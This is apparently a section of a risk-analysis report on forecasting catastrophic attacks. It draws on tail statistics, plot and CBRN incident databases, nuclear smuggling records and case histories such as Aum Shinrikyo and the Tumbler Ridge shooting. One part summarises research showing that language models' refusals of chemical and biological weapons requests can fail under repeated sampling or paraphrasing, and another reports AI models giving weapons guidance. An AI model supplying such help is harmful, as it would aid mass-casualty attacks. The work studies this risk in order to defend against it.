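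Nuclear accidents may be another case. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) collected 174 accidents and found that Fukushima accounted for nearly 60 percent of the total damage. The largest radiation releases were also bigger than a curve fitted to the smaller ones would predict, which the paper attributed to accidents that run out of control. But only 33 of the accidents had a radiation score, so this finding depends on a handful of disasters.

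Their results on cost show more clearly why relying on typical events can be misleading. Among accidents that cost at least $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, while the tail became much heavier. Someone who tracked only the median would have thought the danger was shrinking. They suggest that safety improvements after Three Mile Island may have suppressed small accidents but not extreme ones, although fuller reporting of small accidents could explain some of the change.

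Researchers disagree about how common dragon-kings are. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, report clear evidence in many systems but warn that scarce data makes the field very delicate. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) describes the evidence as inconclusive in several cases, including earthquakes. An event far above the curve may come from a special mechanism, or it may be a very unlucky draw from a heavy tail.

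A separate mechanism for the largest events can bias an estimate in either direction. Extrapolating from small events makes the largest ones look too rare in Sornette's examples, but in Reich and Porter's analysis, including smaller attacks may have made an attack like 11 September look too likely. An analyst who suspects a separate mechanism therefore has reason to trust the curve less, but not necessarily to raise the estimate.

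### Does a pathogen belong on the curve?

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* extrapolates about as far as possible. It uses a power law for chemical and biological attacks, taken from earlier research, in which an attack ten times as deadly is about three times as rare. Extending this to an attack that kills more than five billion people gives a probability of 1 in 70,000 per attack. The paper fairly calls this a "naive power law extrapolation".

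Clauset and colleagues had found the same slope, an α of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.2, but from only 19 chemical and biological attacks. If α were 1.3, the probability of killing five billion people would be about 1 in 800 per attack, and if it were 1.7, about 1 in 6 million. Ordinary sampling error can therefore change the estimate more than seven thousandfold, before allowing for doubt about the shape of the curve. Their figures also counted injuries, not just deaths. The largest event was a sarin attack in Tokyo, and its 5,012 recorded casualties, a number they describe as erroneously high, are about a millionth of five billion.

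More data of the same kind would narrow the range, but would not show that a contagious pathogen belongs on the curve. A bomb can kill only the people near it, but a contagious disease can spread from each victim to others, so its toll depends on how many people each case infects on average. If an attacker infects 100 people and each case infects 0.5 others on average, the outbreak will die out after about 200 cases. At an average of 0.9, it will reach about 1,000. Above 1, it can keep growing until immunity, treatment or changes in behaviour stop it. A small difference in this average can therefore decide whether an attack causes a local outbreak or a pandemic, and nothing in the record of bombings and shootings shows which to expect.

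This looks like the kind of amplification Sornette describes. Labelling the data "biological" doesn't solve the problem, because some biological weapons don't spread this way. Anthrax, for instance, rarely passes between people, so an anthrax attack has more in common with a chemical attack than with the release of a contagious virus.

The best argument for keeping pathogens on the curve is that human attackers face some of the same bottlenecks whatever weapon they choose. Data on other attacks might therefore help estimate how often groups attempt something very ambitious. Natural epidemics are a better comparison for the number of deaths after a release, because they also spread, but they can't be used to estimate how often someone would start one deliberately. It makes more sense to estimate the two separately than to fit a single curve to everything from shootings to pandemics.

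AI could also make the tail of the curve heavier if it helped attackers more with large attacks than with small ones, and data from before the change would not show it. In Mohler's calculation, even a modest drop in α, from 2.4 to 2.2, roughly triples the death toll that the worst attack has a 5 percent chance of exceeding, from 12,000 to 37,000.

### Forecasting a model's rarest answers

These methods work much better for the behaviour of language models, because researchers can generate many small events and check the forecast. A company may test a model on a thousand queries before release, but users may send it billions, so a harmful answer that never appears in the test could still appear every day after release.

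A model can give different answers to the same query. It may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. Measuring this probability shows how close each refused query came to succeeding, much as traffic engineers measure how close two cars came to colliding.

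They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 10^8 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. In mathematical terms, with Q(n) for the probability that the riskiest of n queries should reach:

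−log Q(n) = C × n^−k

The researchers estimate C and k from the ten riskiest queries in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, which implies that the tails of many distributions take this form once the probabilities are put on a suitable scale.

To test the method, they had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, and 86 percent of these forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72 percent did. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ones, underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for theirs.

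That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could mean a true rate of 1 in 100. Most of the experiments also defined a harmful answer narrowly, as one particular sentence or a key word within it. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted those that contained the key word, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate. But an answer can contain the key word and still be useless to someone trying to make a weapon.

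*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a single query with fewer samples. The method alters a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers often, then corrects for how much less likely the original model is to write the same text. For example, if the altered copy gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write those answers, the original's probability is 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 samples.

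They also showed how much a single test can miss. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests. For one request to another model, an innocent paraphrase raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent.

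Because paraphrases differ so much, a forecast needs a wide range of wordings. Angell and colleagues split 7,725 paraphrased requests at random and used 30 percent to predict the worst results among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but this test was easier than the one by Jones and colleagues because the unseen set was only about twice as large as the set used to make the predictions, and it probably included other versions of the same questions.

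Both tests drew the sample and the unseen queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues note that they studied only attackers who do not adapt, and did not test what happens when real queries differ from those in the evaluation. A company could partly address this by repeating the forecast with recent queries, but a new way around the safeguards could suddenly make the old sample irrelevant. The researchers' forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while a popular model receives billions.

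Even a perfect forecast of this kind would predict only what the model writes. If a company learns that its model will give one dangerous answer in every ten million weapons-related queries, it can use that rate instead of guessing how often the safeguard fails. But the answer could go to a student, a safety tester or someone planning an attack, and the would-be attacker might not understand it, trust it or have the materials to use it.

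## Databases of foiled plots and attempts to acquire weapons

Past attempts are the best evidence of how many people want a weapon and how far they would get. Researchers have compiled databases of these attempts, mostly from news reports, court papers and government statements. Almost all of the cases predate capable AI models, so they show the obstacles attackers faced before AI could help them.

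### How terrorist plots come to light

Most research on terrorism concerns attacks that succeeded. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, studied unsuccessful attacks on the United States. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Dahl explained that people can see after a disaster which opportunities they missed, but not whether taking them would have prevented it. A foiled plot at least shows a measure that worked in that case.

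Dahl later worked with Martha Crenshaw and Margaret Wilson on a database that includes both unsuccessful and successful plots. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), published by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, summarises 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. The researchers called a plot foiled if someone intervened, and failed if the plotters made a mechanical mistake or changed their minds. A plot could be both. They called a plot successful if the plotters carried out the violence they had planned, however many people died.

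Fifteen plots succeeded completely and ten succeeded in part. Overall, 82 percent of the plots were at least partly foiled. Only six failed entirely because the plotters made mistakes or changed their minds. That count is probably too low, because plotters who quietly lose interest rarely leave a record.

The main way of foiling a plot was surveillance in 36 percent of cases, informants in 29 percent, tips from the community in 14 percent, and tips from families in 3 percent. In a later report on homeland security, Dahl similarly found that traditional law enforcement tools had prevented the vast majority of unsuccessful attacks.

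For 114 of the plots, there was enough information to tell when someone discovered the plot and how far it went.

| Stage | Plots discovered at this stage | Plots that got this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating intent | 61 | 14 |
| Acquiring capability | 13 | 30 |
| Practice and training | 1 | 2 |
| Plan laid out | 6 | 26 |
| Implementation | 30 | 42 |
| After the fact | 3 | – |

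More than half the plots were discovered because the plotters told someone what they wanted to do. Only 13 were discovered while the plotters were acquiring weapons or skills. This is discouraging for efforts to detect attacks through purchases, but it may not apply to mass-casualty weapons, because ordering a restricted pathogen should attract more attention than buying a rifle in the United States.

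The right-hand column is a poor measure of how close each plot came to killing people. Of the 61 plots discovered at the first stage, 48 went further, often because the police let them continue. START suggests investigators were probably collecting evidence for a prosecution. A plot that reached a late stage under close surveillance may have been less dangerous than one that ended early by chance.

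### When the police supply the weapon

Twelve of those 61 plots reached implementation. In most of the 12, undercover officers supplied a dummy weapon and waited for the plotters to collect it or try to set it off. Treating all 12 as stings and moving them to an earlier stage lowers the share of plots that reached implementation from 37 percent to 26 percent.

Critics of such stings argue that they create plots, because a lonely man with violent opinions might never have found a bomb, or even thought of one, without an undercover officer's encouragement. Dahl reports that organisations that study federal terrorism prosecutions have argued that the government exaggerates how many plots it has foiled. Defenders can reply that someone who presses the button on what he thinks is a bomb has shown he is willing to kill, and might otherwise have met a real accomplice.

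A sting can provide strong evidence of intent, but it is weak evidence of ability, because the police have removed the obstacles that stop most people. The bomb is a dummy, so the risk depends on what the same person would have done alone, which nobody can observe. It would help to know how many people turned the officers down. If an officer offers a bomb to 50 people and only one accepts, that person is unusual, but if 30 accept, the result may mostly reflect how persuasive the officer is.

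Stings also affect how severe the plots look. The police choose the dummy weapon, so someone who might have managed a knife attack can be recorded as a would-be truck bomber. A severity curve fitted to the number of people each plot might have killed would partly reflect the choices of undercover officers.

This makes tallies of foiled plots hard to interpret. When the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, began its list in 2007, it counted at least 19 foiled plots against the United States since 2001. *39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11* (Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill, 2011) raised the count to 39 and credited the Bush administration's policies on intelligence and information sharing. More plotting or more stings could also have produced the increase. START found that attempted and successful plots both rose steeply after 2010, which is better evidence of a growing threat because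 running more stings can't produce successful attacks.

The police can also pose as buyers, as undercover German officers did in 1994 when they intercepted about 0.4 kilograms of plutonium at Munich airport, according to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*. Because the buyers were police, the case isn't evidence that any terrorist wanted plutonium. It does show that smugglers had obtained real plutonium, probably from a Russian research institute. A sting with a dummy bomb can't reveal this kind of weakness in the security of dangerous materials.

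### Are larger plots easier to stop?

A large plot should give investigators more chances to find it, since it usually needs more people, materials and time. START's data are consistent with this, although they compare types of attack and attacker rather than the number of people each plot was meant to kill. Almost half the plots involved explosives and almost a third were armed assaults. The bombings were more likely to be foiled than the armed assaults.

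People working alone also succeeded more often than teams. START classed 14 percent of plots as the work of true lone wolves, who acted without outside direction or face-to-face contact with fellow conspirators. Of the lone wolves and possible lone wolves, 63 percent had some success, compared with 21 percent of plots overall.

That gap exaggerates the advantage of working alone. Two-thirds of the plots involved only one person, but START didn't count someone as a lone wolf if they had met people they believed to be fellow jihadists, even if those people were undercover officers. The category therefore consists largely of people whom informants never reached, so its high success rate partly follows from the definition. Lone plotters who gave up without telling anyone are probably also missing from the data.

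Even so, the pattern is mildly reassuring about catastrophic attacks, as long as they require a team. A plotter who used AI instead of recruits would give the police fewer chances to hear about the plot. They would still be sending their plans to an AI company's servers, but the company would have to recognise the plot from those messages.

### From interest to use of a biological agent

Bombings and shootings are only loosely comparable to an attack with a pathogen. In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (1998) tried to document every publicly known case since 1900 in which someone used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. For the 2001 revision, Carus examined 269 alleged cases and confirmed 180, excluding covert action by governments.

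| What the perpetrators did | Terrorists | Criminals | Other or uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a threat or hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |
| Showed interest only | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Acquired an agent but did not use it | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Acquired and used an agent | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |

Threats and hoaxes are a separate kind of crime, since many of the people behind them never tried to obtain an agent. Excluding them leaves 43 cases in which someone was at least interested in a real agent. The perpetrators acquired one in 33 of these cases (77 percent) and used it in 21 of those 33 (64 percent). Seven of the 21 uses (33 percent) killed someone. Terrorists were behind 14 of the 43 cases. They acquired an agent in eight, used one in five, and killed no one in any confirmed case.

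Excluding hoaxes, Carus's cases consist of 21 uses, 12 cases that ended at acquisition and only 10 that ended at interest. Far more people must have read about biological weapons and gone no further, but they left nothing for a researcher to find. Multiplying the ratios therefore gives a clearly wrong result, that one in six people who take an interest in biological agents will go on to kill someone.

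The ratio of interest to acquisition is very sensitive to these missing cases. If nine in ten people who stopped at interest left no record, the true number of such people would be 100 instead of 10, and the share who acquired an agent would fall from 77 to 25 percent. If 99 in 100 left no record, the share would fall to about 3 percent. The later ratios are probably less distorted, because an arrest or an outbreak is more likely to leave a record. But some uses may also be missing, since Carus notes that poisoners often chose biological agents because they hoped the death would look natural.

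The recorded harm was small, with 881 casualties, 93 percent of them from two cases. In the larger case, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars in 1984, and about 751 people fell ill. Criminals caused all 10 deaths, and none of them killed more than three people. The ratios therefore cover the steps from interest to poisoning but not the step from poisoning to mass death, which no case reached.

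Most of Carus's cases date from the 1990s, including 19 of the 27 that involved terrorists. Carus saw this as a sign of growing interest, but researchers were also looking much harder for cases. The first unclassified attempt to identify all bioterrorism incidents dates from 1995. Carus had originally found only 12 terrorist cases, three of them from the 1990s, and it was only after further research that most of the cases came from that decade.

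### Chemical, biological and nuclear plots since 1990

START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* covers ideologically motivated cases involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It includes attacks, failed attempts to use an agent, plots, and very early plans ("proto-plots"). *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced the database with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. *Breaking taboos*, a study of why insurgents seek such weapons, counts 224 of these events (43 percent) as uses.

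Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes an expanded version with 593 events up to 2024. Of these, 284 (48 percent) were attacks or attempted attacks. They killed at least 546 people and injured at least 5,845, though these totals are too low because some attacks have no public casualty figures. Only 65 of the attacks are known to have killed anyone with a CBRN agent.

The overall ratio mostly reflects chemical events. Binder's percentages imply that about 456 events involved a chemical agent, and that about 237 of these, or 52 percent, were attacks or attempts. About 132 events involved a biological agent, and about 28 of these, or 21 percent, were attacks or attempts. About 18 events involved attempts to acquire nuclear material, and none led to a nuclear explosion. The biological ratio would be somewhat higher if it excluded groups that considered both chemical and biological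 weapons and chose chemicals. Even then, it would be weak evidence about pandemics, because every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has involved a toxin, which can't spread from person to person.

Motive makes an even larger difference. Two of the 22 events involving right-wing extremists were attacks or attempts, compared with 70 of 199 for Islamists and all 22 for opponents of abortion. Researchers probably learned about anti-abortion plots only when an attack took place and so missed the plans that were abandoned, whereas the police were watching Islamist groups closely enough to find their early plans.

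Police activity also affects the trend. Binder found that attacks did not rise and fall with non-attacks, which are plots that ended before anyone tried to use a weapon. Non-attacks appeared to increase when enforcement did. During the Islamic State's campaign in the 2010s, non-attacks surged and declined one to two years after attacks did. An analyst who used interrupted plots as an early warning would have noticed this danger late and kept worrying after it began to recede.

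Of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, 12 led to a plot with conventional weapons. In Sydney in 2017, a cell directed by the Islamic State dropped a chemical plan, tried to put a bomb on an airliner, and returned to a chemical plan before the police stopped it. Binder suggests that many successful conventional attackers may also have considered a CBRN weapon first. If so, the database is missing early plots by people competent enough to carry out a conventional attack.

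### Why a capable group may not follow the ratios

Most people in these databases were poorly equipped for what they wanted to do. Binder concludes that violent non-state actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, although the education of 393 of the 541 people in a companion database is unknown. In Carus's survey, by contrast, everyone who made someone ill with a biological agent had basic scientific or medical training. Pooling trained and untrained people in one ratio will overstate the danger from the untrained and understate the danger from the trained.

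The people who succeeded also had modest aims. Carus found that most wanted to kill or sicken particular people, often by contaminating their food. Only a couple of groups clearly wanted to kill on a large scale, including Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and considerable money. Neither managed it with a biological weapon, but two failures are very weak evidence about whether the next capable group would fail.

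A step that almost everyone passed in one setting may stop people in another. Carus found that access to a biological agent had rarely been the limiting factor, and that using one to cause mass casualties was much harder. For that kind of attack, acquiring an agent in the twentieth century was therefore less alarming than it sounds. Pathogen controls and the skills available to attackers have both changed since then, so the hardest step may be different today.

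In Binder's data, at least 43 percent of the attacks took place in or near an active insurgency, and insurgents' use of chemical weapons has become more sophisticated over the past 40 years. Insurgent groups often have more money than terrorist cells and a more stable place to work. The comparison supports only the general point that better-resourced groups get further, because insurgents have shown little interest in biological weapons.

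Recording only ideological attacks also excludes some of the most harmful people. In Binder's data on individuals, 12 people each carried out a plot that killed at least five others, for a total of 203 deaths. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one was known to have an advanced education. START has therefore begun a separate database of criminal cases. Its first 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Many involved insiders, who could use their employers' materials or access. An insider may not need to make any suspicious queries or purchases.

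These results make it unwise to apply a historical ratio to AI users. If a model supplied some of what scientific training used to provide, the old ratios would be too low, even if researchers had measured them perfectly. Researchers need experiments to find out whether models can do this, because the databases cover too few people who used AI.

### What nuclear smugglers get hold of

The acquisition stage is more informative for nuclear weapons, because nobody can make a nuclear bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control. It contained 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only 14 percent involved nuclear material of any kind,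 and most of that can't be used in a weapon. The rest involved things like lost industrial gauges and contaminated scrap metal.

The agency divides incidents by whether they were connected with trafficking or malicious use. Nuclear Engineering International gives the totals for each group through 2025. The breakdown of weapons-usable material comes from an older fact sheet, IAEA (2019), which covers incidents through 2018.

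| Connection with trafficking or malicious use | All incidents to 2025 | Highly enriched uranium, to 2018 | Plutonium, to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely | 359 | 12 | 2 |
| Undetermined | 1,120 | 3 | 1 |
| None, or unlikely | 3,147 | 18 | 1 |

The 14 trafficking cases with weapons-usable material were about 5 percent of the 285 recorded at the time, and 0.4 percent of all incidents. Another year added five trafficking cases, none with such material, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*. For 2024, the IAEA reported only three incidents likely to involve trafficking or malicious use. None involved plutonium or highly enriched uranium, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's overview of the 2025 fact sheet. The last seizure of a kilogram or more of potentially weapons-usable material was in 1994.

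The total of 4,626 incidents is a poor measure of nuclear terrorism risk because most of them involved lost equipment and scrap. But the incidents without a criminal motive should not all be discarded. Highly enriched uranium turned up more often in those incidents than in trafficking incidents, including in metal recycling, and if a scrapyard can receive it by accident, the controls on it have failed.

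Even the small number of serious cases depends on how the IAEA counts them. An earlier IAEA summary counted 16 trafficking incidents with highly enriched uranium or plutonium between 1993 and 2005, two more than the later count for a period twice as long. The agency changed how it groups incidents between the two counts, and warns that the figures aren't directly comparable. Yearly totals can be misleading too. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but Nuclear Engineering International attributes the increase to late reports of earlier incidents. Reporting is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025.

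A second list of incidents could help to estimate how many the IAEA's list misses. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies searched public sources and found 870 incidents between 2013 and 2017, or 174 a year. The IAEA's long-term average is similar, at about 180 a year, but the two lists may contain different incidents. Suppose each list had 170 incidents in a year and 85 appeared on both. The IAEA would then have recorded half of the incidents on the other list, which suggests that it records about half of all incidents and that the true total is around 340.

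This calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Outsiders can't do it for the real lists because the IAEA keeps its individual reports confidential. It also leaves out smugglers skilled enough to stay off both lists. AI companies could use the same approach to estimate how many suspicious users each company overlooks, but the estimate would likewise leave out users careful enough to avoid detection by any of them.

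### Amateur thieves and leaking stockpiles

Most nuclear smugglers who get caught are amateurs. The IAEA describes many trafficking incidents as opportunistic, with improvised planning and little money or technical skill. It says the usual motive is financial gain. A few cases looked better organised and involved people with a record of trafficking. Some sellers had no radioactive material and were trying to cheat their buyers.

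Incompetent nuclear smugglers are the easiest to catch, so their prevalence in the record doesn't show that they dominate the trade. A thief who steals uranium before finding a buyer is likely to meet an undercover officer, while one who steals to order may never need to advertise. The IAEA doesn't know how many sales have succeeded. The record is compatible with almost no professional smuggling and with a small amount that nobody has detected, so it isn't enough to determine how likely terrorists are to obtain a bomb's worth of material.

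The amateurs are more useful as evidence about supply. In its earlier summary, the IAEA wrote that some small uranium cases were "of little concern" as a terrorist threat but showed security vulnerabilities at facilities. A thief's incompetence makes the vulnerability look worse, since a more capable person could presumably have exploited it too.

Zaitseva and Steinhausler describe an engineer at a Russian research plant who began stealing highly enriched uranium in 1992. He took small amounts almost daily, and the plant's accounting system was not sensitive enough to detect the losses. They also count 25 incidents since 1992 in which authorities intercepted a total of 39 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Most of it came, or was suspected to have come, from Russian nuclear facilities.

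Thefts of other radioactive material point to a different weakness, which is security during transport. Almost 55 percent of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts in the IAEA's database occurred during authorised transport, rising to nearly 70 percent in the past decade. The material has not been recovered in more than 59 percent of the transport cases. Many thieves may have wanted only the vehicle or the scrap value of the equipment, but better transport security would stop both them and people who want to use the material to cause harm.

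The size of a seizure can also be misleading. In some cases involving weapons-usable material, the IAEA found indications that the seized grams were samples from larger unsecured stockpiles. A few grams are too little for a bomb, but they are alarming if they came from a larger stockpile, and investigators can find that out only by tracing the material to its source.

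## Case histories: what was visible before attacks

A case history describes one attack in much more detail than plot databases, which cover hundreds of cases. It traces events back from the attack to show who saw signs of it and whether those signs indicated how many people would die.

### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. It had been trying to kill large numbers of people for five years, mostly unnoticed. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs those years from interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, in a project led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, nobody seems to have questioned the key members in detail about their biological weapons before this project,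 because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons that had hurt people.

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio run by Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Its violence grew gradually. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body secretly burned. The next year, members killed the dead man's friend, who wanted to leave the group, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with the lawyer's wife and baby son. The humiliating defeat of Asahara's candidates in a 1990 parliamentary election seems to have led him to try to start the apocalypse he had been predicting.

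In 1990, members of Aum Shinrikyo drove trucks around the Tokyo area, spraying a liquid they hoped contained botulinum toxin. Their targets included the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two US naval bases. By one estimate, they had made 450 tonnes of the liquid. It had no effect on mice, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no sign of illness. The attacks hurt nobody, and the police didn't know they had happened.

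This was a huge biological attack in money, effort and number of targets, but it was nowhere near succeeding. Bleek thinks the cult probably never had bacteria that could produce the toxin, and that several other obstacles would probably have stopped it even if it had. An analyst who knew about every release would have learned a great deal about what Aum wanted but very little about how close it was to succeeding.

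In autumn 1990, police arrested three Aum leaders for fraud over a land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum took the arrests to mean a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. It did not revive its biological programme until 1992. The police had interrupted a weapons programme without knowing it, so no count of foiled plots at the time could have included it.

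In 1993 Aum Shinrikyo sprayed what it hoped was deadly anthrax from the roof of its building in a residential part of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. The bacteria turned out to be a strain used in vaccines, which explains why nobody fell ill. A test in 1993 would still have shown that a religious group was spraying anthrax bacteria over a neighbourhood. The samples were probably the best chance anyone had to discover the cult's biological weapons programme.

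Aum had more success with chemistry. Danzig argues in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that this was because growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while someone with the right training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe. The cult started work on a sarin plant in November 1993. In April 1994, lawyers for its victims told police in Kanagawa, near Tokyo, that Asahara had been talking about sarin in his sermons, but the police did not put the group under surveillance. On 27 June, members released sarin in Matsumoto, killing seven people and injuring more than 500.

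The police first suspected a local man who had called for help and kept chemicals at home. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, newspapers reported traces of sarin at or near Aum's commune over the following months and linked the cult to the attack, which Aum denied.

Nobody put these signs together, partly because they reached different police forces. Japan organises its police by prefecture, so Kanagawa handled the lawyer's disappearance, Kumamoto the land fraud and Nagano the Matsumoto attack, while the commune was in Yamanashi. Making sarin was not a specific crime in Japan until after the subway attack. Aum's official recognition as a religious organisation in 1989 also gave it considerable protection from interference. The Tokyo police began to investigate it seriously only in early 1995, according to the International Institute for Counter-Terrorism's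 *The Anti-Semitism of Japan's Aum Shinrikyo*.

In late February 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo abducted a man in Tokyo whose sister belonged to the cult. Within weeks the police had connected Aum to the kidnapping and were preparing raids. The cult's leaders found out and attacked the subway two days before the raids began. Fear of a raid seems to have hastened the attack, although in 1990 it had led Aum to dismantle its weapons. By 1995 the cult had sarin and had already used it to kill.

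Of all these signs, only the Matsumoto attack gave a fair idea of the scale of what followed. The same group used the same weapon, and the death tolls were similar. The targets of the biological releases would have suggested a far worse danger, while their results would have suggested none.

Bleek concludes that failed attacks may be "harbingers" of more successful ones, since failure did not deter Aum and the group grew bolder each time it got away with a crime. That was certainly true of Aum, but groups that gave up after a failure would rarely have left a record. Official records are incomplete even for Aum. Japan's Ministry of Justice lists 13 cases in which Asahara was convicted, and notes that prosecutors limited the number of charges to speed up the trial.

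People also overestimated how many groups like Aum there would be. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior public figures and political scientists in the United States predicted a mass-casualty attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. No attack on the scale they feared followed. We can learn from one extraordinary group that an attack is possible, but not how often such groups form.

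### The anthrax letters

Bleek knows of only one other case in which someone outside a government tried to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

The FBI spent years pursuing a scientist whom the government later cleared, then concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the evidence never went before a jury. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the spores had come from.

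If the FBI was right, almost none of the usual precursors existed. Ivins worked with anthrax every day, so he didn't need to steal or buy it, and he needed no recruits. Investigators found no series of failed releases like Aum's. The closest thing to a smaller attempt was the first batch of letters, mailed three weeks before the second. Doctors identified the first case of anthrax only five days before the second batch was postmarked, which left very little time to act on the warning.

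A panel of behavioural experts later reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. But the panel already knew that the FBI had blamed him. Many people with a troubled psychiatric history work safely for decades, and the panel was not asked to distinguish Ivins from them.

Aum Shinrikyo's repeated attempts to use biological weapons killed nobody, while the 2001 anthrax letters killed five people with hardly any warning. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that an absence of failed attempts is poor evidence of safety where people have legitimate access to dangerous organisms.

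### The Norwegian attacker

On 22 July 2011, Anders Behring Breivik set off a bomb in the government quarter in Oslo, killing eight people, then shot 69 others dead at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. He had prepared alone and had successfully carried out complex chemical syntheses for his explosive. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) use his case to argue that people overrate tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions.

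Breivik's bomb is good evidence that a determined person working alone can complete a difficult chemical project. This is consistent with Danzig's view that recipes work well for chemistry and badly for biology. To extend the argument to viruses, Brent and McKelvey cite past efforts to document how to produce them, and conversations in which three AI models from 2024 gave guidance that the two judged accurate. Breivik's success with a bomb doesn't show whether a beginner could follow that guidance in a laboratory.

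Breivik's preparations left few traces that anyone acted on. Months before the attacks, Norwegian customs gave the security service a list of a few dozen people who had bought from a foreign chemicals dealer. The list included Breivik, who had made a small purchase. The official commission on the attacks concluded that the service could have become aware of him with better working methods, but found no grounds to say that it could and should have prevented the attacks. A name on such a list is weak evidence of a planned attack, since most of the others on it presumably had no plans to hurt anyone.

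Even a complete record of Breivik's chemical purchases would have been a poor guide to the death toll. The bomb was the technically difficult part of his plan, but the shooting killed almost nine in ten of the victims. An analyst who ranked the threats by how frightening they sounded would have put the guns last, below the bomb and the biological weapons his manifesto advocated. Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that Breivik obtained anthrax or the means to spread it.

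### Tumbler Ridge

An 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot her mother and half-brother at home on 10 February 2026, eight months after OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before killing herself.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company had handled the shooter's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The shooter then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after her name became public.

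Some of what is known about the decision comes from people suing the company. According to a lawsuit on behalf of a wounded 12-year-old, quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". According to Mother Jones (2026), staff debated whether to notify the police and company leaders decided against it; the Wall Street Journal first reported this, and OpenAI later confirmed it.

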